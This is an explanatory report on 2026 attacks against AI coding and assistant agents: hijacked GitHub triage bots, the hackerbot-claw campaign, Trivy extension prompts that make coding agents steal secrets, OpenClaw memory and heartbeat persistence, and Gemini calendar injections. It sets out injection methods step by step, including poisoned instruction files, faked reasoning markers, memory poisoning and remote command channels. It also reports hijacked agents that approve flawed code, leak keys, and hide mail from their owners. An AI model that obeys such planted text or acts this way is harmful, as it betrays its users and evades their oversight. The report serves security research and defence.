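
Just before, the account that Bargury identified had used the older kind of attack against a test repository owned by the software company New Relic. It created a branch (a separate line of development) whose name the shell would run as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack much as they prevent SQL injection, but the same remedy doesn't work for an issue title in a prompt.

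### What the recommended fixes would have stopped

Khan recommended three changes. The first was to remove the agent's shell and file-editing tools. The issue title would still have reached the model and might have produced a misleading reply, but the agent could not have installed the package. Without code on the runner, the attacker could not have filled the cache.

The second was to stop using the cache in any workflow that holds publishing credentials. An attacker could still have run code on the triage runner and stolen the key for Claude, but the nightly job would have downloaded fresh packages and never run the attacker's files. Without the cache, the builds would have taken a few minutes longer.

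The third was to publish nightly releases under different names and with a different publisher account. This would not have prevented the theft, but the stolen tokens would have worked only for nightly releases. People who had chosen to install those would still have been at risk.

Cline removed the agent and stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so an attacker could no longer steal one and use it later. Likhith says earlier releases were already published without such tokens, which is hard to reconcile with Cline's account unless the old token had remained valid alongside the new method.

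### Flaws in Anthropic's own action

Khan's first fix would have left the agent able to read files and make a few GitHub calls. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in claude-code-action that shows how even those tools could leak a secret. Anthropic had expected that strangers might influence the agent's shell commands, so it ran those commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, and Linux presents a program's settings, including any keys, as a readable file.

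The researchers planted a request disguised as a compliance review. Claude read the file and printed its own API key without the first few characters, as instructed. Omitting them kept the model from recognising the key as a secret and got the key past GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May. A similar attack on Cline might have exposed its Claude API key, but not the publishing tokens, which were never on that runner.

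Four days before Microsoft's post, RyotaK's *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) described a more serious flaw in the same action. Its check on who could trigger the agent let through every GitHub App, a kind of account for automated software. Anyone can register such an app and use it to open an issue on any public project, but the check relied on the assumption that the project's administrators had installed it. RyotaK opened an issue that looked like a failed attempt to read a description and included commands that would supposedly fix the problem. Claude followed the commands, read the runner's secrets and wrote them into the issue.

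Those secrets included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the project's code. Anthropic ran a similar workflow on claude-code-action's own repository, so an attacker could have changed code that other projects run in their build systems. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed the check four days later. Anthropic rated the flaw and related problems 7.8 out of 10 for severity and kept fixing other leaks into the spring.

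RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example issue-triage workflow used the same setting as Cline's, which let any user trigger the agent. Anthropic described the setting as risky in its documentation, but many projects had copied the example.

### How common the problem is

Daelman found the same pattern in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a private copy with test credentials, text in an issue made the agent write its keys into the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the flaw within four days. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had similar problems. It hasn't named them, and CyberScoop reports that Aikido withheld some evidence while working with affected companies. Microsoft saw real attempts at prompt injection in public repositories that used agents from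 several vendors.

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues ran the broadest test so far in *GitInject* (2026). They counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that mention claude-code-action, 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. These figures show how widely people use the agents, not how many of the workflows are vulnerable.

GitInject runs each attack on the real GitHub. It creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, plants the attack in an issue or a proposed change, and checks what the agent did, for example whether a token appeared in a public comment. The researchers used the real site because the outcome often depends on details that simulations leave out, such as where GitHub's software stores a token. AgentDojo, a widely used simulated test, missed 10 of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, and two other simulations missed all of them.

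The team tried eleven attacks on five workflows, in 23 combinations, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Fifteen combinations worked with at least one model, though four of those only increased the project's bill, by up to $1.11 per proposed change. Of the six combinations that used the text of an issue, as the Cline attack did, only one worked. In that one, Cline's agent, running on OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, published a list of the owner's private repositories.

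These results don't show that models have learned to resist the Cline attack. The issues Isbarov and colleagues used made obviously sensitive requests, for a token or a list of private repositories, while Khan asked for a package installation, which looks like routine setup. Isbarov's team also didn't test Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used. They ran each attack five times, and even five failures in five runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%.

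Attacks through configuration files did much better. Coding agents look in a project for a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md, and treat it as coming from the project's owner. An outsider can include one in a change he proposes, and the workflow may load it before the agent reviews that change. Seven of the nine models obeyed such files, though Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did not. (The attacker hackerbot-claw had tried the same approach on a Claude-based reviewer in February, and failed.)

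In one test, Isbarov and colleagues proposed a code change that compared two secret values insecurely. Claude noticed the flaw when it reviewed only the code. When the change also included a CLAUDE.md file with a note that another team checked such comparisons, Claude reported that the comparisons were fine. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this attack, because it needs no shell and steals no credential.

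The team then tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through proposed changes, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews:

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not store the GitHub token with the project's files | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including CLAUDE.md, before the review | 3 | 4 |
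| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge changes | 9 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Trusted authors only, plus the first three measures | 0 | 3 |

The first measure takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, including those that don't use an agent. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but the agent then doesn't review anyone else's work. That would defeat most of the purpose of an agent like Cline's, which was there to answer bug reports from the public.

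## An AI-run attacker against an AI code reviewer: hackerbot-claw, 2026

In late February 2026, somebody used a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw to attack the build systems of at least seven open-source projects, including ones owned by Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Most of the attacks exploited ordinary mistakes in GitHub workflows. In one project, the attacker instead tried to give orders to a code reviewer that ran on Claude, as the attacker itself did if the profile was accurate.

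Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, dates the campaign from 21 February to 2 March and gives three different totals: code execution in "at least 4 out of 7" projects, code execution in "at least 6", and five of the seven compromised. Later reports explain most of the difference. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts only three confirmed cases: the vulnerability scanner Trivy, the directory awesome-go, and Akri, a tool for managing small devices. Datadog has since confirmed a fourth. In Microsoft's project, a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes, which suggests that the attacker's command ran but doesn't prove it. In RustPython, the build system began to execute the command but hit a decoding error. Adding these two uncertain cases to the four confirmed ones gives six.

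### How autonomous the attacker was

The claims about autonomy and about the model both come from the attacker. Cohen tried to test the autonomy claim against the account's public activity. The account first uploaded changed code eleven seconds after copying one project, which is too fast for someone typing. That is evidence of automation, but an ordinary script could have done it too.

Other traces suggest a person. The account's profile page updated itself through a GitHub workflow, and somebody had started 10 of its 69 runs by hand, in four sessions. After the attack on Trivy, the attacker made the page update less often, which drew less attention to the account. Cohen concludes that a human operator chose the targets and the techniques and used a language model to write and submit the attacks. (The summary at the top of the same report is more dramatic, and calls autonomous operation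 highly likely.)

### How the attacker got code to run

The attack on awesome-go, a very popular list of software written in Go, shows the most common flaw. Anyone can propose a change to a GitHub project by opening a *pull request*, and many projects run a workflow to check each one. GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets from a workflow that an outsider's pull request starts. The `pull_request_target` trigger instead runs the workflow with the project's own permissions, which is useful for jobs such as adding labels. The trigger is safe as long as the workflow never executes anything the outsider wrote.

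The workflow in awesome-go used this trigger, downloaded the outsider's version of the project, and ran a quality-check program from it. The attacker added a function to that program that Go runs automatically before everything else. Sharma counts six attempts over 18 hours. The first four failed, the fifth ran the attacker's code, and the sixth also sent the project's access token to the attacker's server. The token expired about an hour later. Until then, the attacker could have used it to change the project's code, but nobody has established whether that happened.

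In other projects, the attacker hid shell commands in file or branch names, as in the earlier attack on New Relic's test repository. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* quotes security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares these flaws to SQL injection. Programmers can fix them as precisely as they can fix SQL injection.

The attacker got into a Datadog repository through a file name. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the first pull request failed but a second one, 18 minutes later, worked. The attacker used it to add a branch and a harmless commit. Company-wide rules blocked changes to the main branch and to releases, and the workflow held no critical secrets.

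### The takeover of Trivy

Trivy had the same kind of flaw. Developers use Trivy, which Aqua Security maintains, to check their software for known vulnerabilities. One step in the vulnerable workflow loaded a helper from the folder that held the outsider's copy of the project, so the workflow executed code from pull requests, although whoever wrote it had noted in a comment that it never did. The workflow also had access to a much more powerful token, with rights across Aqua's open-source projects.

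Evidence from the project's logs points to a theft earlier than 28 February, the date Sharma and Cohen both give. They describe hackerbot-claw opening a pull request, stealing the token and using it within the hour. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* traces the theft to a pull request opened a day before hackerbot-claw's, just after midnight UTC on 27 February, by a throwaway account. Its payload searched the build machine's memory for secrets and sent them out about nine minutes later. One of Trivy's maintainers believes, based on the audit log, that the same attacker was probably behind both accounts.

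Robert relays the maintainers' timeline in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*. Unauthorised use of the token began around noon on 27 February. On 28 February, the attacker left a message in the project claiming to have revoked the token as a favour. The token evidently still worked, because early on 1 March a script used it to delete the project's releases. The attacker then made the repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. Build systems that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working. Aqua restored the project the same day, and the maintainers found no changes to its source code.

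Aqua then made a mistake much like Cline's. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the company did not fully replace its credentials after the February theft. On 19 March, an attacker used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy and redirect nearly all the version labels of its GitHub action to code that stole passwords and keys. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* counts more than 10,000 workflows that refer to that action, and considers it highly likely that the attacker used the token stolen in February. The March malware carried the name of a known criminal group, TeamPCP. Continued access links the two attacks, but it doesn't prove that the people who ran hackerbot-claw carried out the second, since stolen credentials can be passed to others.

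None of this required a language model on the victim's side. Trivy's workflow would have run the same code for any attacker who found it.

### A false instruction file for the reviewer

At ambient-code/platform, another of the seven projects, the attacker found a workflow in which Claude reviewed pull requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treats a project's CLAUDE.md file as standing instructions from the project's owner, which is reasonable when only the maintainers can change the file. But this workflow used pull_request_target and fetched an outsider's copy of the project before starting Claude, then had Claude read CLAUDE.md as the "master project instructions". The workflow therefore treated the outsider's file as trusted because of its name and location.

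The attacker replaced 109 lines of documentation in that file with instructions for Claude to add a line to the project's README, save the change to the project, and post a comment approving the pull request. Twelve minutes after Claude refused, he tried again in a new pull request, presenting similar instructions as the project's review guidelines.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both times and posted warnings to the maintainers. Its reasoning, preserved in GitHub's job summary, shows how it identified the second attempt. The file reached Claude twice, once as instructions and once in the *diff*, the list of changes it had to review. From the diff, Claude could see that the pull request had replaced real documentation with the instructions. It also recognised that the banners and commits in the instructions had nothing to do with a review. It wrote that it would "post an honest review instead".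 The job took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

That comparison depends on reviewing the file and obeying it in the same session. If a maintainer had merged the change, later sessions would have loaded the same instructions with no diff to show where they came from. Claude warned about this in its first review.

If Claude had obeyed, a second control would have stopped most of the attack. The workflow had an *allowlist*, a list of the only commands the agent could run, which let Claude read pull requests, list issues and post comments. Claude could not have edited the README or saved anything to the project. It could still have posted the false approval, since writing comments was its job, and a maintainer who trusted the reviewer might have merged the attacker's change.

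Isbarov and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's agents, like Claude, load their own instruction files from an outsider's pull request. Two of the researchers' attacks through such files also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. They also point to earlier attacks on the coding assistants that developers run in their editors. One, the Rules File Backdoor of 2025, used invisible characters to hide instructions from anyone who checked the file. In those earlier cases, a developer had adopted a poisoned file from a template or a public collection. The attack on ambient-code didn't require this, because the pull request delivered the file directly to the agent that was about to review it.

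### Why a few refusals prove little

Datadog's rules kept the attacker out of its main branch after his code had run. Sharma therefore gives Claude too much credit in writing that its detection was the only defence that held in the whole campaign.

A few hours after the file-name attack on Datadog, the same account opened two issues in the company's main project, where a workflow uses Claude to pass new issues to the right team. One issue told Claude to label every open issue as reviewed by hackerbot-claw, and the other told it to add the attacker to the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude ignored both. Hamsen and colleagues noticed that the attacker had known about some of the defensive instructions in Claude's prompt and had told it to disregard them.

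Four refusals in four attempts are about what one would expect even from a model that fails fairly often. Hamsen and colleagues cite a published test in which attackers succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 58.4% of the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of working, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.584,\qquad p\approx 0.084,\qquad (1-p)^4\approx 0.70.$$

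Even this weaker model would refuse four attempts in a row about 70% of the time. The calculation is only illustrative, since real attackers learn from their failures and the test did not involve code review. But it shows that a project can learn little about its risk from a short run of refusals.

These attempts were also crudely worded. They asked for visible vandalism, and those at Datadog openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. The note in CLAUDE.md that misled a Claude reviewer in Isbarov and colleagues' tests was far less conspicuous. Attackers can also refine their wording in advance. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of a public GitHub assistant that gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed. Anyone could have tried different wordings in their own repository, read the replies, and attacked the real target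 only once they had a version that worked. The testers could also use GitHub's formatting to hide the injected text from human readers, so a maintainer who had to approve the assistant's work might have seen nothing wrong.

### Commands for the developers' own agents

The attacker also used the token stolen from Trivy to publish two tampered versions of the Trivy extension under Aqua's name on OpenVSX, a site that distributes extensions for code editors. Robert, drawing on the security company Socket, dates them to 27 and 28 February and estimates that they were available for about 34 hours. The 27 February date fits the earlier theft better than it fits Cohen's timeline, in which the attacker did everything in under 45 minutes on 28 February.

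When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five AI coding tools in the background: Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro. It used settings that stop each tool from asking permission before acting, then gave it a prompt. According to Cohen, the prompt in the first version, 1.8.12, was about 2,000 words long. It told the agent that it was conducting a forensic investigation and was legally required to collect passwords, keys and financial data and send them out through every channel it could find, including email and Slack. The shorter prompt in version 1.8.13 told the agent to write its findings to a file and upload them to a new repository in the developer's own GitHub account, which would have looked like normal work to monitoring software.

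The official entry for the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, covers version 1.8.12, and OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) lists both versions as malicious. Neither entry shows that the prompts worked on anybody. Researchers have found no public repository with the name specified in the second prompt, and no one has published the number of installations. The permissive settings only turn off requests for approval. The model can still refuse, as Claude did in its review at ambient-code, although Cohen assumes that agents in these modes simply execute such prompts.

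Attackers had used the idea six months earlier. In August 2025, they stole the npm publishing token for Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, through a flaw in a GitHub workflow, and used it to publish malicious versions. A script in these versions ran on installation and collected credentials from the developer's computer. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with their permission checks off, and prompted them to search for files worth stealing. The script then uploaded the results to a public repository in the victim's own account. The malicious versions stayed online for about five hours.

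In both cases, the attacker was already running his own code on the developer's machine before any agent received a command. He could have searched the files with an ordinary program, and in the Nx attack he partly did. Using an agent meant he didn't have to predict where each developer keeps secrets, and the developer already trusted the agent. Blocking prompt injection in web pages or bug reports would not have prevented either attack, because the prompt arrived as if the developer had typed it. At Cline, by contrast, the attacker got in through the text of an issue title.

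### AI systems that write injections

It isn't clear whether a person or a model wrote the texts that Claude refused. Cohen treats the switch from open commands to "review guidelines" as a sign of human judgement, but a model could also have made that change.

Language models can do this work. By 2024, researchers had automated the writing of injections with a method that adjusts the text using gradients, the mathematical signals normally used to train a model. That method requires access to a model's internals. A language model that rewrites the attack in ordinary language and checks the result needs no such access. Isbarov and colleagues included this option in the software they built for their tests. *Comment and Control* (2026), which studies attacks on GitHub agents, gives an example of an injection that closely fits its target. The injection looks like a routine bug report about logging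 in, and it cites the project's own guide for contributors to justify a harmful "diagnostic" step.

In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built to test the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for attempts that succeed. It drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the text and tries again. In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

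OpenAI used the attacks it found this way to train a more resistant version of the agent. An outsider would have a harder time finding such attacks because he can't read the agent's reasoning after each failure. He can still watch what the agent does, and the GitHub assistant in the penetration tests also explained its refusals.

### What automation changes

Automation makes it easy to look for targets and to try again. SC Media relays a claim that hackerbot-claw scanned 47,391 repositories for badly configured workflows. Nobody has verified the number, but a search on that scale is plausible, since defenders run similar ones. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged the flaw in Trivy's workflow on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack. A small mistake in an obscure project used to be fairly safe because few people would bother to look for it, but automated searching weakens that protection.

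An AI-run attacker can also retry more easily after failing. Hackerbot-claw returned to awesome-go after four failed attempts, to Datadog after one, and to ambient-code within minutes of a refusal. A defence that works 99 times in 100 is less reassuring when the attacker pays only for a few model calls per attempt. Each attempt still leaves a public trace on GitHub, which is how several targets and outside researchers noticed the campaign. GitHub removed the account. The attacker needed no AI to keep his access to Trivy, which came from credentials that Aqua had failed to replace.

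Defenders can automate too, but they may still be too slow. Datadog uses a language model to check incoming pull requests, and it raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious one arrived. The attacker's command had already run and failed 16 seconds before the alert. The attacker's second command ran 15 seconds after the next pull request was opened. Datadog's staff had no time to intervene, so the damage depended on what the workflow already had permission to do.

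## A web page that put an agent under lasting remote command: OpenClaw, 2026

OpenClaw, the agent that an intruder added to Cline's release, is a personal assistant that can manage its owner's calendar, browse the web and run commands on her computer. The owner talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025, and it soon had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

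In February 2026, a team at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a single web page could give an outsider lasting control of an OpenClaw agent. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) describe the attack in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. They built it as a demonstration, with no real victim, and ran the control server themselves.

### From a summary to a standing order

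The attack began when a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page.

1. OpenClaw fetched the page and added its text to the model's context. The text included an instruction to download a script and run it.
2. The researchers had placed that instruction among markers that OpenClaw's own prompt uses to set off the model's reasoning. The planted text therefore looked like something the model had already thought, which is the kind of confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.
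3. The model requested the shell tool. OpenClaw ran the command without asking the user and without a sandbox.
4. The script added a few lines to a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which lists jobs for the agent to do regularly. OpenClaw copies this file into the system prompt at the start of every new chat session.
5. By default, OpenClaw has the model work through that list every 30 minutes. The new lines told it to visit the researchers' server, look for tasks and carry them out.

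The researchers then posted a task on the server. At its next check-in, the agent sent them the file where OpenClaw stores its API keys and chat tokens unencrypted.

The script in step 3 could have stolen those keys immediately. The researchers changed the heartbeat file instead, so they could choose their commands later and keep issuing new ones without luring the user to another page.

OpenClaw wrapped some outside content in labels that marked it as untrusted, and removed copies of those labels from the content so that an attacker couldn't fake them. But it removed only exact copies, so slightly altered ones got through. McCauley and colleagues don't name the model they attacked or give a success rate.

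### Text that the agent reads back as its own

A model starts each session with an empty context, so an agent can remember earlier sessions only if its software saves information in a file and loads it again. OpenClaw has several such files besides the heartbeat list. SOUL.md describes how the agent should behave, and MEMORY.md holds facts about the owner and her work. The agent also loads *skills*, which are saved instructions for particular jobs. Users can download these from a public site called ClawHub.

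The model has learned to treat web pages with suspicion, but if an attacker gets text from a page into one of these files, the agent later treats it as part of its own instructions or memory, which gives it more authority. MITRE (2026), a non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry date.

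McCauley and colleagues recommend a rule from conventional security called "write xor execute", under which a program can't modify the instructions it is running. An agent built this way could not edit its own system prompt, tools or skills, and the user would have to approve any change. The rule would have stopped the attack at step 4 if the software had also enforced it against the script. The rule is harder to apply to memory, because users would soon tire of approving each fact the assistant remembers.

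An attacker can also poison an agent's memory without getting it to run a script. In April 2026 Walsh, in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, tried to hijack an OpenClaw agent that summarised incoming email every hour. OpenClaw's developers had by then fixed many of its early flaws, and Walsh was using GPT-5.4, a newer model that recognised most of his attacks. His direct commands failed, but the agent copied parts of the malicious emails into the daily notes it kept. It had warned the user that the emails looked suspicious, but it left the warning out of its notes.

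Over several days, Walsh sent emails falsely claiming that his address was the owner's other account and should count as internal. After the third email, the agent wrote the claim into MEMORY.md and another file that OpenClaw loads in every session. Walsh could then send the agent orders from that address. One order made it forward all the owner's new mail to Walsh and leave Walsh's messages out of its summaries.

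Unlike a real attacker, Walsh could read the agent's logs, which showed that earlier orders had failed and helped him write more precise ones. He reports no overall success rate. Still, his test shows that the software can save an instruction the model has refused.

### Why deleting the malicious program may not be enough

Conventional malware often survives a restart by adding itself to the list of programs that the operating system starts automatically. Removing the program and its entry keeps the malware from running again.

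In HiddenLayer's attack, the script had finished its work by the end of step 4, so deleting it then would have changed nothing. Only a few lines of English remained, in a file that OpenClaw is supposed to read. Antivirus software looks for malicious code, and those lines contained none. OpenClaw itself carried out the orders, and the owner presumably wanted to keep it.

Walsh, playing the victim, deleted the suspicious emails and felt that he had dealt with them, but the agent's notes still contained the claims. Even if someone had later cleaned up the memory files, the altered email script would have kept forwarding mail until they found and removed it.

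Researchers at the security company Zenity made removal harder still by using a scheduled task to keep their change to SOUL.md in place, as Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes. The task ran every two minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad*, so an owner who corrected the file would soon have found the attacker's text back in it. Changing SOUL.md was an unconventional technique, but the scheduled task that protected the change was a conventional one, and a search for unfamiliar scheduled tasks could have found it.

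### Orders that arrive through ordinary services

Zenity's attack started with a document containing a hidden prompt. When OpenClaw processed the document, it added a chat connection to a Telegram bot that the researchers controlled. The researchers could then send the agent orders as chat messages, and they no longer needed the document.

Careful network monitoring might have detected HiddenLayer's agent, which contacted the same unfamiliar server every 30 minutes. But Zenity's agent used Telegram, which many OpenClaw owners already use to talk to their agents. In a 2024 demonstration by Johann Rehberger, ChatGPT fetched its commands from issues on GitHub, a site that few software companies could block. An agent that does research also normally visits unfamiliar pages. Connection records alone don't show whether the owner or somebody else requested a connection.

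Cardiet (2026) argues in *Prompt Control* that an attacker who can influence what an agent reads may not need a lasting channel, because an email or shared document could carry each new order. But the attacker would have no guarantee that the agent would read the order, and might never learn what happened.

Rehberger's *Agent Commander*, published on Embrace The Red in March 2026, tested remote command more broadly. He built a control server for hijacked agents and got three kinds of agent to join it, using a document, an email and a web page. The agents regularly checked in for tasks written in ordinary English and worked out the steps. In one case, he asked an agent to open its owner's inbox and send him a screenshot.

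OpenClaw's heartbeat suited Rehberger's attack because the agent can complete a heartbeat job without notifying its owner. People also often run the heartbeat on a cheaper model, which is easier to fool. Rehberger advises companies to log the prompts their agents receive and to watch for changes in configuration files. The logs would show why an agent made a connection, but would also contain much private correspondence. He has not released the tool.

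### The promptware kill chain

Security staff use the term *kill chain* for the stages an attack passes through to reach its goal. The idea is that defenders can stop the attack by blocking any stage it depends on. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi, 2026) adapts the term to attacks on language models. It uses *promptware* to mean text, images or audio that make a model do the work of malware, and it covers 36 demonstrations and real incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

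| Stage | What happens | Cases that reached it (of 36) |
|---|---|---:|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions should have prevented | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out for the attacker which files, tools and accounts it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions remain available after the first use | 17 |
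| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, people or applications | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or code running on a computer | 36 |

An attack can skip stages, but Brodt and colleagues argue that command and control requires persistence. Reconnaissance comes later than in a conventional intrusion because the attacker can have the hijacked model do it.

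The paper counts at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages, but its detailed tables list 22. No attack passed through more than five stages. The figure of 17 for persistence comes from the table of individual cases, and the paper's text gives 18.

Persistence takes very different forms in the 17 cases. In nine, including EchoLeak, the malicious text stayed in a mailbox, document or similar source, where a later search might find it again. Six attacks, including HiddenLayer's, changed the application's own memory or settings. One of the other two used a code repository. The other lasted only for a single session, which hardly fits the paper's definition of persistence as surviving "across different sessions".

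The count for privilege escalation also uses a broad definition. EchoLeak qualifies, although Copilot already had permission to read the employee's files. OpenClaw could run any command its owner could, so an attacker who controlled the model had few further privileges to gain.

None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. This shows that longer attacks are possible against real products. It is weak evidence of how common they are, because the cases were selected for their prominence, and researchers who already know that a simple injection works have good reason to try something more ambitious.

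### Where the comparison with malware holds, and where it fails

Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay by the same four researchers, advises defenders to assume that planted instructions will reach the model and to block the later stages. With OpenClaw, requiring approval for shell commands could have stopped the script from running. Protecting the heartbeat file would have prevented the standing order, and limiting which sites could be contacted would have cut the agent off from the server. Brodt and colleagues found much less work on these later stages than on the first two. They list only three types of defence against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

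A program normally executes the same instruction the same way each time, but a model may refuse or misunderstand it. Rehberger saw this repeatedly. One hijacked agent discovered the planted instructions while summarising its daily notes. Another eventually stopped following its heartbeat instructions, and others carried out only part of an order. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks than other models, although Rehberger could find reliable ways around it after some testing.

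Persistence partly makes up for this unreliability. An agent that checks in every 30 minutes does so 48 times a day. If it had an independent 5% chance of obeying an order each time, the chance that it would obey at least once in a day would be

$$1-(1-0.05)^{48}\approx 0.91.$$

Repeated check-ins can also work against the attacker. If the agent had a 1% chance of reporting the order to its owner at each check-in, the chance of at least one report in a day would be about 38%. Both figures are illustrative, since an agent that ignores an order once may well keep ignoring it.

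An unreliable model also makes an attack harder to investigate. Analysts can usually learn what malware does by running it on an isolated computer. But a planted instruction might do nothing on the model they test and still work on the cheaper model that runs the owner's heartbeat.

Attackers who want reliability can use the agent to install ordinary malware, and several demonstrations, including Zenity's, ended with this step. The attack then depends much less on the model, and it involves software that conventional security tools are built to look for.

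### Criminal use since the demonstrations

As of early October 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of criminals hijacking someone else's agent and continuing to command it in plain language, as HiddenLayer and Rehberger did. But criminals have used agents' configuration files to make malware persist.

The clearest example is Hades, a worm that spread through code repositories in June 2026. Some coding agents let a project include a *hook*, a command that runs automatically when a session starts. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, explains that the worm used a victim's stolen GitHub credentials to add such hooks to every project the victim could change. When another developer opened one of those projects in Claude Code or Gemini, the hook ran the worm again. The campaign reached 73 Microsoft repositories. Removing the infected package that started the outbreak did not stop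 the worm, because the hooks were already in other people's projects.

Related malware has the same advantage on a single computer. The Miasma worm, from which Hades descends, added a hook to the developer's own settings. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* warns that reinstalling Claude Code leaves those settings in place. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* also warns that hooks remain after someone deletes a malicious package. In August, Fogel's *ChainDrop* (2026) reported another campaign that used hooks to steal credentials.

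These hooks run a command directly, so the model has no chance to refuse. For tools such as Cursor, Hades instead planted written instructions for the model. Hades received further commands through a conventional background program that checked for them every hour. A second program would delete the user's files if the user revoked the stolen GitHub token, so Fogel advises disconnecting the computer and removing that program before revoking anything.

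Criminals have also targeted OpenClaw's users with fake skills. McCauley and colleagues mention several on ClawHub that told the agent to install a program that steals passwords from Macs, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported more in June. In a separate case, password-stealing malware copied a victim's OpenClaw files, including SOUL.md and an access token. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent Configuration Files and Gateway Tokens* (2026) explains that a thief could use such a token to control the agent remotely if it was reachable from the internet, but doesn't say that anyone did.

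One criminal ran a network of hijacked computers by giving plain-language orders to his own agent, rather than to one he had taken over. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that he used Google's coding agent in more than 200 sessions that spring to control eight computers at a dental clinic. He told the agent that he was an authorised security tester.

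## Calendar invitations that operated devices in a home: Gemini, 2025

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read a user's calendar and email, and can operate lights or heating that the user has connected to Google Home. In early 2025, three researchers in Israel found that an outsider could make Gemini operate these devices by sending the user a calendar invitation. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), describes this and other attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant, which by then also ran on Gemini.

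### From the invitation to the window

The attacker needs the user's email address and a way to get an invitation onto her calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting. They point out that some likely attackers, such as a spouse or a coworker, would count as known senders anyway.

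1. The attacker writes his instructions in the title of the invitation, after markers that imitate the end of the calendar data. They tell Gemini to do nothing yet, and to open the windows when the user says something like "thanks".
2. Some time later, the user asks Gemini what she has on this week.
3. Gemini's main model, the *orchestrator*, plans the work and passes it to specialised agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and so on. The Calendar agent returns the week's events, including the attacker's title.
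4. Gemini tells the user about her events, and she thanks it.
5. The orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, which opens the windows.

Google had tried to prevent one agent from misusing another by letting only the orchestrator start agents and by keeping each agent's context private. But the orchestrator had to see the Calendar agent's output to answer the question, and that output included the planted title.

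The user might never see the invitation's title. Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* explains that her screen lists only five events and hides the rest behind a "Show more" button, while Gemini reads them all. An attacker could send six invitations and put the instructions in the title of the last one.

### Why the attack waited for "thanks"

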